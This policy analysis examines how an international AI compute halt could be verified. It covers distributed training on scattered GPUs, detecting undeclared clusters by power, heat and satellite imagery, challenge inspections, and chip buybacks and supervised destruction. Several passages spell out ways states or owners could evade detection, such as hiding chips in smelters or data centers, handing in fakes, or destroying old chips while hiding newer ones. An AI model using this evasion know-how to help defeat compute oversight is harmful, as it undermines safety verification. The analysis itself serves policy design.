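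Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, gives a better idea of how much home hardware an organizer could gather. At its peak it performed 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. Epoch AI calculates that a network with that speed could complete a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days, which is 20 times the proposed limit. The project's peak was equivalent to about 2,400 H100e at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, or 0.06 percent of the middle estimate for today's gaming cards. But its volunteers could work on separate pieces of the problem, whereas participants in a training run have to keep exchanging updates. It also recruited in public, which a banned project couldn't do.

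Scattered cards may be more useful for improving a finished model than for training one from scratch, and people can already download many capable models. In reinforcement learning, many machines can use the model to produce attempts at a problem while a smaller group scores them and updates the parameters. The machines producing attempts don't have to send updates to the model or hold all the extra data that training requires. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project, used more than 800 machines in this way to improve a model with 32 billion parameters. The machines producing attempts used four times as much computing power as those doing the updates.

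Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no fundamental technical obstacle to training over the internet remains, though the company has an interest in saying so. Epoch AI agrees that frontier-scale runs are probably feasible, but doubts that anyone will gather enough computing power over the internet to match the frontier this decade. Epoch's doubt is more reassuring under Plan A than under a halt with a fixed limit.

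### How a secret network might be caught

Rahman's simulations suggest that developers could exceed every existing or proposed training limit using sites that are each too small to require reporting. Exceeding the 10<sup>24</sup> limit would take less than $2 million of hardware. These results are for data-center chips. They rest on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, so the estimates for hundreds or thousands of sites are uncertain.

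This finding led MIRI to add the memory limit to its draft proposal to close the gap, as its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains. The limit would force a cheater to use about five times as many sites. According to the post, it would also nearly double the cost, while Rahman's later paper puts the increase at roughly 50 percent for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

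Rahman also rates other ways of catching a secret network:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
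| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Whistleblowing works well against private groups because somebody has to buy, install and repair the hardware at every site, and any of those people could report it. Inspectors who find one site may also find evidence of the others. Since the newest methods can continue after losing some participants, Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time. Traffic monitoring works poorly because a site can use less data than an ordinary household connection carries, and encryption hides the content.

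The ratings would look worse for gaming cards in homes. A registry would have to include millions of families, and a memory limit written for HBM would not cover their cards. Someone pooling these cards for an illegal project wouldn't need to send technicians, because volunteers maintain their own machines, and the volunteers might not know that the project was illegal. But a network of thousands of strangers is hard to keep secret. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably detect an attempt to pool large numbers of gaming cards.

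Better training methods could weaken that protection by reducing the number of participants a project needs. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes distributed training as one of the main ways to train a catastrophically dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters. It suggests that a memory limit might be enough. If not, a regime could lower the threshold for monitoring clusters, which would cause the same problems as lowering it to keep up with better algorithms.

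### What to do about consumer cards

Researchers have given less attention to accounting for consumer GPUs than to accounting for AI accelerators. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves consumer GPUs to further research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only uses of thousands of high-end chips, though it lists large, decentralized collections of AI chips among the things inspectors must rule out.

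The simplest policy is to exempt cards outside covered clusters, much like the nuclear exemption for small quantities. This places no burden on gamers and keeps inspectors out of their homes, but it doesn't stop volunteers from pooling cards or help inspectors find a hidden rack.

A regime could also monitor bulk purchases. Nvidia's dominance would make this easier, since it has about 94 percent of the market, according to PC Gamer's *Gamers are buying fewer graphics cards according to a new research report*. Other companies build and sell many of the finished cards, so they and the distributors would have to report too. If sellers reported orders of 20 or more high-end cards, most gamers would be unaffected, but studios, gaming cafés and computer builders would have some extra paperwork. Workshops that refit cards for servers should probably report every batch. Someone who wanted 4,700 cards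 could still avoid reporting by splitting the order among hundreds of buyers or buying secondhand, and the rule would not cover stockpiles bought before it began.

Makers could instead limit what future cards can do. Nvidia tried this in 2021, when it slowed cryptocurrency mining on the RTX 3060, but it then accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. A limit on AI would be harder to design because games now use the same circuits to sharpen images and generate frames. A cap on memory or on links between cards would be harder to undo with software, but it would make the cards worse for gamers and artists. Limits on future cards would also not affect the roughly 200 million existing ones, which would take about five years to replace at the current rate.

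Registering every owner would, in theory, cover the most hardware. At $10 a card, the paperwork for 200 million cards would cost $2 billion, not including any checks for accuracy. Checking would mean asking to enter people's homes or making their computers report to a government, which Scher and Thiergart recognize as a serious privacy problem.

The register would also contain many honest mistakes. If owners of 5 percent of the cards forgot to report a sale, a move or a broken card, 10 million entries would be wrong. At the middle estimate's average computing power per card, those cards would amount to about 210,000 H100e, enough to hide 21 clusters of 10,000 H100e among the errors.

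Monitoring bulk purchases and the workshops that refit cards, while leaving single cards alone, seems the best compromise. It puts most of the burden on buyers who could build a cluster, and it doesn't require millions of gamers to prove they are only playing games. Some cards could still be pooled without the regime's knowledge, and it would have to rely on informants and intelligence agencies to find the larger networks.

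## Searching for sites that were not declared

Some accelerators will not be declared, and sales records may not show where they went. Inspectors then have to look for the buildings that house them. A running cluster uses electricity, gives off heat and needs staff, and any of these can reveal it if the cluster is large enough.

### How much power a cluster needs

An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 draw 7 megawatts and 500,000 draw 350 megawatts, not counting the equipment around them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts on their own and about 150 with overhead. The table applies the same ratio of total power to chip power to other sizes.

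| H100s | Chips alone | With overhead | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 350 MW | 750 MW | A very large aluminum smelter |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 150 MW | A small aluminum smelter |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 15 MW | A large car factory |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 1.5 MW | A large office building |
| 100 | 70 kW | 150 kW | A supermarket |
| 16 | 11 kW | 24 kW | About 20 American homes |

Newer chips do the same work with less power. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts and an A100 only 400, but the B200 does far more computing, so 10,000 H100e would need 12.5 megawatts as A100s, 7 as H100s and about 4.4 as B200s. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which would cut the power needed for a given amount of computing to a quarter in three years. Chips that are already hidden don't become more efficient, so the trend helps a cheat mainly if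 the regime starts late, when there are newer chips to hide.

### Which methods work at which size

MIRI's draft agreement includes two tables that rate each search method by cluster size, one for a government searching its own territory and one for foreign inspectors. These are some of the ratings for foreign inspectors, with sizes in H100e:

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
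| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | – | – |
| Power monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | – | – | – |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |

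For domestic searches, Scher and colleagues raise their rating of interviews to "very useful" for clusters of 100 H100e or more, presumably because a government can question its own residents freely. They lower whistleblowers and power monitoring to "somewhat useful". These ratings are based on judgment, not tests. The high ratings for inspections also assume that inspectors have already learned where to go through another method.

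### Satellite and thermal images

A data center's cooling equipment is its most recognizable feature from above. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a cluster of 10,000 H100e fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers of a kind usually found on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100e has chillers that look like those on a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

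In a test reported in the same paper, software for recognizing data centers identified every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and the test didn't include deliberately disguised sites.

Epoch AI maps American data centers from public sources, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that it may miss obscure data centers below 100 megawatts. A 100-megawatt site could power about 67,000 H100s. Intelligence agencies have better images and more analysts, but they would also get false alarms. If software scanned a million large buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads.

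Images are more reliable for checking a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of data centers in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with company announcements and finds inconsistencies. Thermal images can help show whether a site is running. Stanford's HAI institute describes an experiment in which analysts used them to conclude that a dormant North Korean reactor had probably restarted.

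SatVu, a satellite company, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its 3.5-meter-resolution images show when a data center starts up, whatever the weather. The claim about weather is doubtful, since thick cloud blocks the heat radiation that such satellites detect.

### Power lines, permits and purchases

Large clusters need substations and transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. A state could bury the lines, but Scher and colleagues point out that the digging would take a long time and also be visible.

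Utility records can reveal a data center in a building that looks ordinary from above. A data center draws almost the same power day and night, while most offices use much less at night. But cold stores, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads, and *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. It also cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could probably work through a list of the larger sites, but not the smaller ones. They would also have to get the records from the government they suspect, or steal them, and a site with its own generators wouldn't appear in them.

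Construction also leaves records, and *AML for AI as a Verification Mechanism*, a forum post, proposes combining building permits, grid connection requests, cooling upgrades, job advertisements and water use to find undeclared sites. Most of the databases it lists are American, so Chinese investigators could search the United States more easily than Americans could search China. Sales records for large chillers and transformers might be useful in both countries, but a state could order the equipment for a real factory and put the cluster inside it.

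### Places that provide cover

Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a smelter that produces 250,000 tonnes a year runs at about 400 megawatts. Ten thousand H100s hidden there would add less than 4 percent, and the smelter could keep its power use unchanged by making about 9,400 fewer tonnes of aluminum a year. Inspectors could compare electricity use with output, as the IAEA did at South Africa's enrichment plant, but both figures would have to be accurate to within a few percent. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter instead, since server racks are obvious from inside.

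Military bases are harder to check because states keep real secrets there, which gives them good reason to refuse visits. The bases may also have their own power supply. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to supply at least tens of megawatts of electricity.

An ordinary data center may be the best place to hide AI chips, because power lines, cooling equipment and technicians are expected there. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data-center power went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen, but thousands of buildings still hold mostly ordinary servers. Inspectors would have to go inside and look at the machines, some of which run classified government networks.

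Teague and colleagues consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than underground sites or disguised industrial buildings. They find that 100,000 H100s at a depth of 35 meters probably wouldn't warm the surface enough for satellites to detect, except in calm water. But perhaps only 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables, and other governments can track them. Repairs would be a bigger obstacle, because at the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3.1, a cluster of that size would have a breakdown about every half hour.

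### Chips in storage

Chips that are switched off draw no power and give off no heat. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 H100s in their servers would weigh about 160 tonnes and fill six or seven shipping containers. Any warehouse could hold them. Inspectors would have to rely on purchase records, someone who helped move the chips, or luck.

The owner of hidden chips still needs somewhere to run them, so inspectors could look for buildings with large grid connections and cooling systems that nobody seems to be using. A state could evade this search by waiting until it needed power for the chips and then closing part of a factory to supply it.

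A banned run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take 10,000 H100e only 28 hours, so it could be over before an analyst looked at the next thermal image. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on the same chips would take about four months. Heat and power evidence is therefore more useful against long projects than against a single run just above the limit.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

People can reveal sites that satellites can't detect, including a warehouse of unused chips. A secret cluster needs technicians, suppliers and AI researchers, and Scher and colleagues want to make it safer for them to talk. Their draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It doesn't offer money, because states may see that as paying their citizens to betray them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* favors rewards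 and cites three people who shared $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money.

The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each person had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 people would have an 87 percent chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 people an 18 percent chance. A state can try to lower these odds by choosing loyal staff, keeping them on the site and threatening their families. Rahman's low rating for whistleblower rewards against states therefore seems more realistic than the "very useful" rating in MIRI's table, at least for small clusters.

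Regular interviews would give people a chance to speak if their government had blocked other ways of contacting inspectors, though coaching would be a problem here too. Intelligence agencies can recruit informants or break into computers without permission. Intercepting a cluster's internet traffic may reveal little, because most of the communication in a training run stays inside the building and the owner can disconnect the cluster from outside networks. Sensors on the ground can pick up vibrations from an underground site, but only if someone already suspects the site and can get close to it.

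### Whether several methods are better than one

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, partly because the sites can be small. They think a state with enough chips could probably hide several 5,000-chip clusters that train together, each drawing only about 6 megawatts. They still recommend watching data centers.

Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about combining methods. They describe six "largely independent" layers of verification. Three rely on security features in chips or devices attached to them, and the other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. They expect that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself.

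That seems too optimistic for chips that disappeared before the regime began. Nobody can attach a monitoring device to a chip or check its security features if they haven't found it. That leaves mainly the three layers that depend on people, all of which get weaker if the staff is small and loyal. Tracking chips is also limited here, because it works best from the factory onward and these chips have already left the records.

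Several methods improve the odds greatly only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three methods each have a 50 percent chance of finding a site. If their failures are independent:

*chance that at least one finds it = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 87.5 percent*

Now suppose that half of all possible sites are easy to find and half are hard. Each method finds 80 percent of the easy sites and 20 percent of the hard ones, so its average is still 50 percent. Together, the three methods would find 99 percent of the easy sites but only 49 percent of the hard ones, or 74 percent overall. A state that knows which sites are hard to find will choose one of those, so the chance of finding it is 49 percent.

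An underground site with its own generator could evade satellites, utility records and thermal images. Adding an informant or a purchase record would help more than adding another kind of image, because an employee can still report a site that is hidden from view. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* compares combining methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, so that one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the methods have different weaknesses.

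### Challenge inspections and the veto

Once inspectors suspect a site, they need to get inside. Under the MIRI draft, any member state could request a challenge inspection based on credible information. If the agreement's Executive Council approved, the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. These measures matter because 1,000 H100s in their servers weigh about 16 tonnes, and a truck or two could remove them overnight.

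The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in each country. This limits harassment, but it also prevents inspectors from following up many weak leads. At that rate, checking the 10,000 false leads in the satellite example would take 500 years. Even if only 200 sites looked equally suspicious and one of them held the cluster, a year's 20 inspections would have a 10 percent chance of finding it.

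A bigger problem is that the council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The country under inspection also has to approve the inspectors. Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote against it. Even so, no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

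Baker and colleagues note that, after a veto, a regime could presume that the state refusing to cooperate has broken the rules. The United States and China would also keep their own intelligence programs and could threaten sanctions. But a refusal is hard to interpret when the site is a military base, because an honest government might refuse too.

The two governments could agree that neither may vote on inspections of its own territory, and let inspectors cover equipment unrelated to AI. Each would then have to accept foreign inspectors at its most secret sites based on the other's suspicions. They may prefer to keep the veto, in which case challenge inspections would be much more useful against other countries than against the two with the most chips.

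## Buying back, collecting and destroying chips

When inspectors find an undeclared cluster, or its owner comes forward, someone has to decide what happens to the chips. How the first owners are treated will affect whether others declare their chips.

### What to do with a chip once it turns up

| Choice | For | Against | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it in place under monitoring | Lawful work continues | Every site needs cameras or inspectors | Yes |
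| Move it to a monitored building | Fewer sites to watch | Needs spare space and power | Yes |
| Buy it | Gives the owner a reason to come forward | Costs public money | Yes, by resale |
| Disable it | Quick, and keeps the chip for later | A skilled owner may undo it | Depends on the method |
| Destroy it | Nobody can ever misuse it | Ends its lawful uses too | No |

Buying a chip only changes who owns it. The government still has to run it, store it or destroy it.

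Scher and colleagues would keep most working chips in use so that people could keep using existing AI models. They acknowledge that a country that quit the agreement could immediately start a banned run on the chips in its monitored buildings. If the chips and the supply chain were gone, it might need a decade or more to rebuild them. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, a blog post, argues for that outcome and says that consumers would mainly be giving up AI, since phones and laptops have hardly improved lately. That may be a bigger loss than it sounds, because Google and Meta also use these chips to recommend content and place advertisements, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and few people think of those uses as AI.

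Destruction is also permanent, so if governments later raised the training limits, they could put only the monitored chips back into use. The United States and China would each worry about having destroyed more than the other, so they would probably have to shred chips in matched batches.

The simplest way to disable a chip is to switch it off and have inspectors check that it stays off. Scher and Thiergart also suggest modifying existing chips so they can only run finished models, using firmware updates, better chip security and probably operating licenses. That would preserve many lawful uses, but a state could probably defeat the security in chips already sold. For now, it seems best to monitor working chips and destroy broken ones and any that are too scattered to guard.

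### MIRI's offer to owners

MIRI's draft would let owners of small clusters sell their chips to the government instead of moving them to a monitored building and using them remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest incentives such as subsidized electricity, and they think these programs could bring in a large fraction of the chips each country has to collect domestically.

Owners will probably need an incentive to give up their chips, because a chip can lose value when it leaves a working data center. Barkr, a company that values chips as loan collateral, reports in *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) that the biggest influence on a used chip's price is whether it sits in a building with secure power. An owner who has to unplug 200 H100s also loses the use of the room, the wiring and the cooling.

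The government would also buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody could repair them and run them somewhere unmonitored. That price has to be higher than what a repair shop would pay. If a shop can fix a broken H100 for $5,000 and sell it for $25,000, an offer of $2,500 won't attract many sellers.

### What a buyback would cost

A regime could leave the chips of the five largest owners where they are. Everyone else held the remaining 29 percent of the world's AI computing power, about 5.8 million H100e, at the end of 2025.

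Nobody has reliable prices for used chips. Hashrate Index calls concrete pricing data the most requested and least available information in this market. Barkr puts a used H100 at $25,000 to $30,000 and a used A100 at $10,000 to $15,000. Dataku, an anonymous blog, gives $19,500 for the H100 and $8,000 to $12,000 for the A100. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) reports about $7,800 for a refurbished A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, and mentions a Reddit user who saw them sell for $2,000 to $4,000. Laurent warns that such figures are mostly asking prices. For the B200, only estimates for new chips are available. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, cites $30,000 to $50,000.

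The table uses a price within each range and an assumed mix of chips. It treats Chinese models as if they were Nvidia's.

| Chip | Stock (H100e) | Number of chips | Price each | Full price | Half price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.2 million | 625,000 | $10,000 | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| H100 | 2.6 million | 2.6 million | $25,000 | $65 billion | $33 billion |
| B200 | 3.0 million | 1.3 million | $40,000 | $52 billion | $26 billion |
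| Total | 5.8 million | 4.5 million | | $123 billion | $62 billion |

The full-price total would be about $95 billion at the lowest of the main price estimates and $153 billion at the highest. The stock of chips may have doubled since the end of 2025, which would roughly double the total unless prices fell.

A government could spend less by buying only from owners who would otherwise have to move their chips. By the earlier estimate, clusters of 16 to 1,000 H100e hold nearly 3 million H100e worldwide, which would cost about $64 billion at the same average price. Most of these owners might prefer to keep their chips and use them remotely. Barkr reports that specialist cloud companies rent out H100s for well below $3 an hour. At $2.50 an hour, a chip rented all year brings in $21,900 before expenses, so its owner has little reason to sell it for $25,000. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*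 reports that almost no rental capacity was available in early 2026, which would make owners even more reluctant to sell.

The half-price column may not apply everywhere. Scher and colleagues note that the American government could seize chips under the Constitution's Takings Clause, but only if it paid appropriate compensation. Courts generally take that to mean market value, so the government could pay less only to owners who chose to sell.

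Gaming cards would be cheaper to buy per unit of computing power. Buying the 60 million useful cards in the middle estimate given earlier would cost $30 billion at an assumed $500 each, or about $7,000 per H100e. But most gamers would spend the money on a new card, so the program would mainly pay for upgrades.

### Setting the price

An owner who hides a chip keeps its value if nobody finds it, and loses the chip and pays a fine if somebody does. An owner who cares only about money will sell if the offer is above:

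*lowest price that works = (1 − chance of being caught) × value if hidden − chance of being caught × fine*

The table assumes a fine of $10,000 per chip.

| Chance of being caught | Hidden H100 worth $25,000 | Hidden H100 worth $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $21,500 | $44,000 |
| 30% | $14,500 | $32,000 |
| 50% | $7,500 | $20,000 |

The right-hand column may be more accurate under a ban, since buyers have already paid about twice the maker's price for smuggled chips in at least one deal.

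The offer also has to stay below the price of a new chip, or traders could buy new chips and sell them to the government at a profit. IntuitionLabs cites a price of about $25,000 for a new H100, so an offer of $32,000 would earn a trader about $7,000 per chip. If a hidden chip is worth $50,000 and the chance of being caught is 30 percent, any offer high enough to stop hiding would also attract traders. If the chance of being caught rises to 50 percent, an offer of $20,000 is enough to stop hiding and is still below the price of a new chip.

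*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* suggests paying people who hand over unaccounted-for chips, "perhaps with a big mark-up". A regime could do this more safely by paying only for chips whose serial numbers appear in sales records from before a cutoff date, which would exclude new chips. Owners who expected the mark-up would still have a reason to wait instead of declaring early, so a better schedule would pay the most in the first month and less in each month after that.

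The government should also set a separate price for each model. At the prices above, one H100e costs about $31,000 when bought as A100s and $17,000 when bought as B200s. At a flat rate of $25,000 per H100e, the government would pay $57,500 for a B200 that costs $40,000 new, but only $8,000 for an A100 that sells for $10,000. Owners would keep their old chips, and traders would order new ones to resell to the government.

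### Australia's gun buyback

After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996, Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and bought them from their owners. The Australian Capital Territory Legislative Assembly's debate record, *1997 Week 11 Hansard (4 November)* (1997), says that payments followed average dealers' prices from March 1996. These prices predated the shooting, so neither the ban nor the buyback could distort them. But the government didn't publish the price list until August, and owners in the territory had to wait for their money. A chip regime with a 120-day deadline would need its price list ready on the first day.

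Owners handed in 643,726 banned guns. This was an estimated 40 to 80 percent of all banned guns, so between about 160,000 and 970,000 were not handed in. Police could verify each gun they received, but they couldn't tell how many they were missing because they lacked complete registers from before the ban.

Totals can also make a buyback look more successful than it was. Alpers and Rossetti (2016), in *Australian Firearm Amnesty, Buyback and Destruction Totals*, count 758,471 guns, including those that owners gave up without payment. Johns (2004), in *Firearms Restrictions*, reports that 19 percent of the guns surrendered in New South Wales were legal ones that their owners no longer wanted. A chip buyback would probably attract many old A100s in the same way, especially since each new generation lowers what buyers will pay for old chips (Princeton CITP, *AI Chip Lifespans*).

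Some Australian owners kept their banned guns for two decades after the 1996 laws. A 2017 amnesty brought in almost 2,500 automatic and semi-automatic guns of the kinds those laws targeted, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2018), even though keeping an unregistered gun could mean up to 14 years in prison. Australia also had to pay again when it widened the ban. Parliament of Australia's *National Firearms Amnesty 2017* records a 2003 buyback of 68,727 handguns, with a budget of A$69 million. A chip regime that lowered its threshold from 16 H100e to 8 would similarly need a second buyback.

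The number of items collected in a buyback can differ from the fall in the number registered. Reuter and Mouzos (2003) report that owners surrendered more than 162,000 handguns for about £90 million in Britain's 1997 buyback, but the number of guns on certificates fell by only 109,000. Some owners may have bought other guns, or the register may have been incomplete.

Chips should be easier to trace than the guns Australia bought back, because makers and sellers have records of most serial numbers. Missing one also matters less, because a single hidden H100 is nearly useless for a banned training run, while a single hidden gun can kill someone. But Australia is an island that made none of the banned guns, so few new ones arrived to replace those it collected, whereas chip factories would still be running.

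### Russian uranium and chemical weapons

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, enough for about 20,000 weapons. Russia diluted it into reactor fuel before shipping it, and American power companies had burned much of it by the time the last delivery arrived in December 2013. American monitors visited the Russian plants and had instruments there to measure the uranium during dilution. They did not watch Russia take the warheads apart, and Russia kept hundreds of tonnes of weapons uranium outside the deal.

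The purchase worked partly because the diluted uranium was still worth money. Shredded chips are worth almost nothing, so the closer parallel is moving chips to a monitored building where they can keep generating revenue. The uranium seller was also willing, owned all of the material and needed the cash. A government that wants secret computing power has no reason to sell and does not need the money.

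The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and eight countries eventually declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. International inspectors watched the agents being destroyed and checked the amounts. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stock in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. Countries also had to declare the plants where they had made the weapons. They declared 97, and Scher and colleagues note that most have been verifiably destroyed.

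"Declared" is an important qualification. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never joined the treaty, and Israel signed it without ratifying it. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a large stock. Inspectors could confirm that those weapons were destroyed, but they could not confirm that Syria had declared everything, and they never accepted its declaration as complete. They later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017.

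Chips would be much quicker to destroy than nerve agents, which can kill the people handling them. Fifty sites that each shredded 1,000 chips a day could destroy all 4.5 million chips in the cost table in three months. The politics would be harder, because chemical weapons belonged to governments and had no lawful use, while most chips belong to companies that make money from them.

### Destroying a chip under supervision

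MIRI's draft forbids governments to destroy AI chips without oversight, because a pile of ground-up silicon can't show whose chips went into it. Each destruction would need an approved method and a certificate, and nobody could reuse or sell the parts without permission. Scher and colleagues leave the details to an annex that nobody has written. A workable procedure might go like this:

1. Inspectors read the serial number on the board and the one stored in the chip, and look for both in the sellers' records.
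2. They confirm that the chip is genuine with a signed reply or, for older chips, a timed calculation.
3. They put the chip in a sealed container, and cameras and a log follow the container to the shredder.
4. Staff grind the processor and memory into pieces a few millimeters across. Drilling a hole in the board or cutting its connectors would not be enough, because workshops already move processors and memory from one board to another.
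5. Inspectors from both sides sign a certificate with the serial number, date and place, and the register marks the chip as destroyed.

Salvage is a risk at the third and fourth steps, since the memory in a discarded accelerator may be worth stealing. On an H100, the memory stacks share a package with the processor, so they go into the shredder together. On a gaming card, the memory chips sit separately on the board, and staff would have to account for each one. Weighing the scrap is a poor way to detect theft. If a thief removed 100 packages of 100 grams each from 1,000 boards weighing 1.5 kilograms each, the scrap would be only 10 kilograms lighter, or 0.7 percent. Inspectors should instead count the packages just before grinding.

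An owner could also hand in fakes and keep the real chips, much as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly showed auditors dummy servers. The test at the second step would catch a fake handed in as a working chip. It can't be run on chips handed in as dead, so inspectors would have to open a random sample of those and compare the silicon with that of a genuine chip. The government should also pay much less for dead chips than for working ones, or traders will collect dead boards from around the world to sell to it.

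False claims about the past are harder to check. A company might say it threw away 200 chips in 2024, when no inspector was there. Investigators could ask for the recycler's invoice, the company's tax write-off and any warranty claims, and search for the serial numbers in later repair or software logs. They could also compare the number with expected failures. At the failure rate assumed earlier, a cluster of 1,000 chips would lose about 143 in three years, and chance alone would rarely push that above 165. A claim of 200 would justify a visit, although poor cooling could explain it. Chips with no proof of disposal should stay in the unaccounted stock.

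### Who would come forward

Combining an amnesty, a fair price and a credible penalty could work well for small owners, since most of them bought their chips to make money. Owners of single cards may be especially willing to sell, because their cards are harder to resell. Barkr finds that complete eight-chip servers sell about four times faster than individual cards, which need a compatible machine. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports a new marketplace for used GPUs, and the marketplace's transaction records could help a government contact recent buyers.

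An amnesty needs a closing date, and owners have to believe that penalties will follow. Australia's 2017 amnesty may have reassured anyone who had kept a banned gun since 1996 that another chance would eventually come.

Rewards for informants could save more money than they cost. At $2,500 per chip, a technician who revealed a cluster of 1,000 chips would receive $2.5 million. If rewards raised an owner's chance of being caught from 10 to 50 percent, the lowest buyback price that would persuade the owner to sell a $25,000 chip would drop from $21,500 to $7,500. Police could also pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. Scher and colleagues recommend these sting operations at home but expect them to cause disputes over sovereignty if one country runs them in another.

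None of this puts much pressure on a state that wants to cheat. It would pay any fine to itself, its own police would decide whether to investigate, and it values a secret cluster for what it can train, not for its resale price. MIRI's ratings reflect this. Scher and colleagues rate storage and compensation programs as very useful against clusters of 100 H100e or fewer when a government is collecting chips on its own territory, but as only somewhat useful at every size when foreign inspectors are trying to verify another country's compliance.

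A state could use a buyback as cover for hiding more powerful chips. It might shred 50,000 A100s (about 16,000 H100e) in front of foreign inspectors while hiding 10,000 B200s (23,000 H100e). The destruction certificates would all be accurate, but the state would have hidden more computing power than it destroyed.

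## Whether old chips stop mattering

Governments could avoid much of the cost of finding and buying old chips if those chips would soon stop mattering. An old chip can break, or its owner can run out of spare parts and usable software. Newer chips can also make it too expensive to run by comparison, or add so much computing power that its share of the world total becomes tiny. But newer chips don't reduce the number of calculations a hidden old chip can do.

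### Why an interruption is not a dead chip

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or one about every three hours. Tom's Hardware attributes 148 of them to GPU failures, including faulty links, and 72 to the GPUs' memory. It puts the failure rate at around 9 percent a year, which follows from those two numbers:

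*(148 + 72) × (365 ÷ 54) ÷ 16,384 = 9 percent*

That rate counts faults, many of which don't permanently disable the chip. The chips in a training run work in step, so one fault can stop all of them. Engineers then restart from the last saved copy of the model, and the faulty chip may work again after a reset. Even if each of the 220 faults had permanently disabled a chip, Meta would have lost only 1.3 percent of its H100s during those 54 days.

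The number of interruptions also depends on how well engineers run the cluster. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that an earlier Meta run on 992 A100s needed more than 105 restarts in 60 days. That is one for every 14,000 GPU-hours, compared with one for every 50,000 in the Llama 3 run. Yet the same paper reports that H100s have memory errors about three times as often as A100s.

Newer data from other fleets also show that many faults are temporary. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) draws on 855 days of error logs from Delta, a University of Illinois machine with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. Operators could clear many serious errors by resetting a GPU or restarting its server, and they replaced GPUs whose memory repairs kept failing. One fault disabled a server for 23 hours, but a restart fixed it.

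*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines maintenance tickets from a cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Hardware accounted for 41 percent of the tickets, software for 46 percent and the building or its environment for 13 percent.

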